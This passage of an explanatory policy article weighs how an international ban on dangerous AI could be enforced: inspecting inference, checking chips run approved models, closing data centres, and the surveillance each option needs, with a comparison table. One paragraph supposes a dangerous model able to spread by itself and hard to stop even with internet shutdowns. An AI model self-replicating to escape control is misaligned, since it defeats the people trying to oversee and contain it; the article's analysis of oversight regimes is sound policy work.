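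He would at least monitor inference at the company that trained the model and watch for anyone trying to take the weights. Inspectors could monitor inference by looking for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, but this might require them to read what users ask. Or they could check that the chips were running only approved models. This seems clearly better for privacy because it would reveal much less about users, but it would not stop people from misusing an approved model.

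If a dangerous model's weights became public, Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from using them. For a model that could spread by itself, he cites a RAND report that explored shutting down global internet infrastructure, but he doubts that even such measures would work. A ban that began before anyone had trained a dangerous model would therefore need far less surveillance than one that began afterwards. Barnett treats existing models as safe enough to leave in use. If he is wrong about any that are freely downloadable, it is already too late to control them through a few hundred large data centres.

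### Whether closing the sites avoids surveillance

Krueger argued that the hardware should be dismantled because governments would otherwise have to watch everyone closely. Closing factories and data centres would make some inspections unnecessary. The table compares closure with a ban that leaves the known sites open under inspection.

| Who or what the authorities watch | Sites open under inspection | Known sites closed |
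|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Which designs are in production | Whether production has stopped |
| Data centres | What the chips compute | Whether the chips are gone or without power |
| Customers of AI services | Possibly samples of their requests | Nothing at closed sites |
| Small owners | Registration, and transfer of larger sets to monitored sites | Surrender of their chips |
| Researchers | Funding, interviews and perhaps publications | The same |
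| Home users | Nothing at first, more if training needs fewer chips | The same |
| Hidden clusters | Sales and power records, satellite images, informants | The same |

Closing a data centre would protect its customers' privacy. Nobody would need to put a monitoring device on its cables, and an inspector could confirm that the empty building uses no power without learning anything about its former customers. The two governments would also not have to trust monitoring equipment that is still experimental.

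Officials would still have to search for hidden clusters for as long as the ban lasted, which would require sales records, the power to enter suspicious buildings, and informants. They would also have to guard the chips they had removed, unless they destroyed them.

Closing data centres might give the police more people to watch. If existing AI services stayed available under inspection, only someone who wanted to train a forbidden model would have much reason to hide a cluster. If governments shut those services down too, many companies and individuals would want their own chips to run models they had already downloaded. Police looking for a few secret training clusters would then have to sort through thousands of illegal chip owners who were only running existing models.
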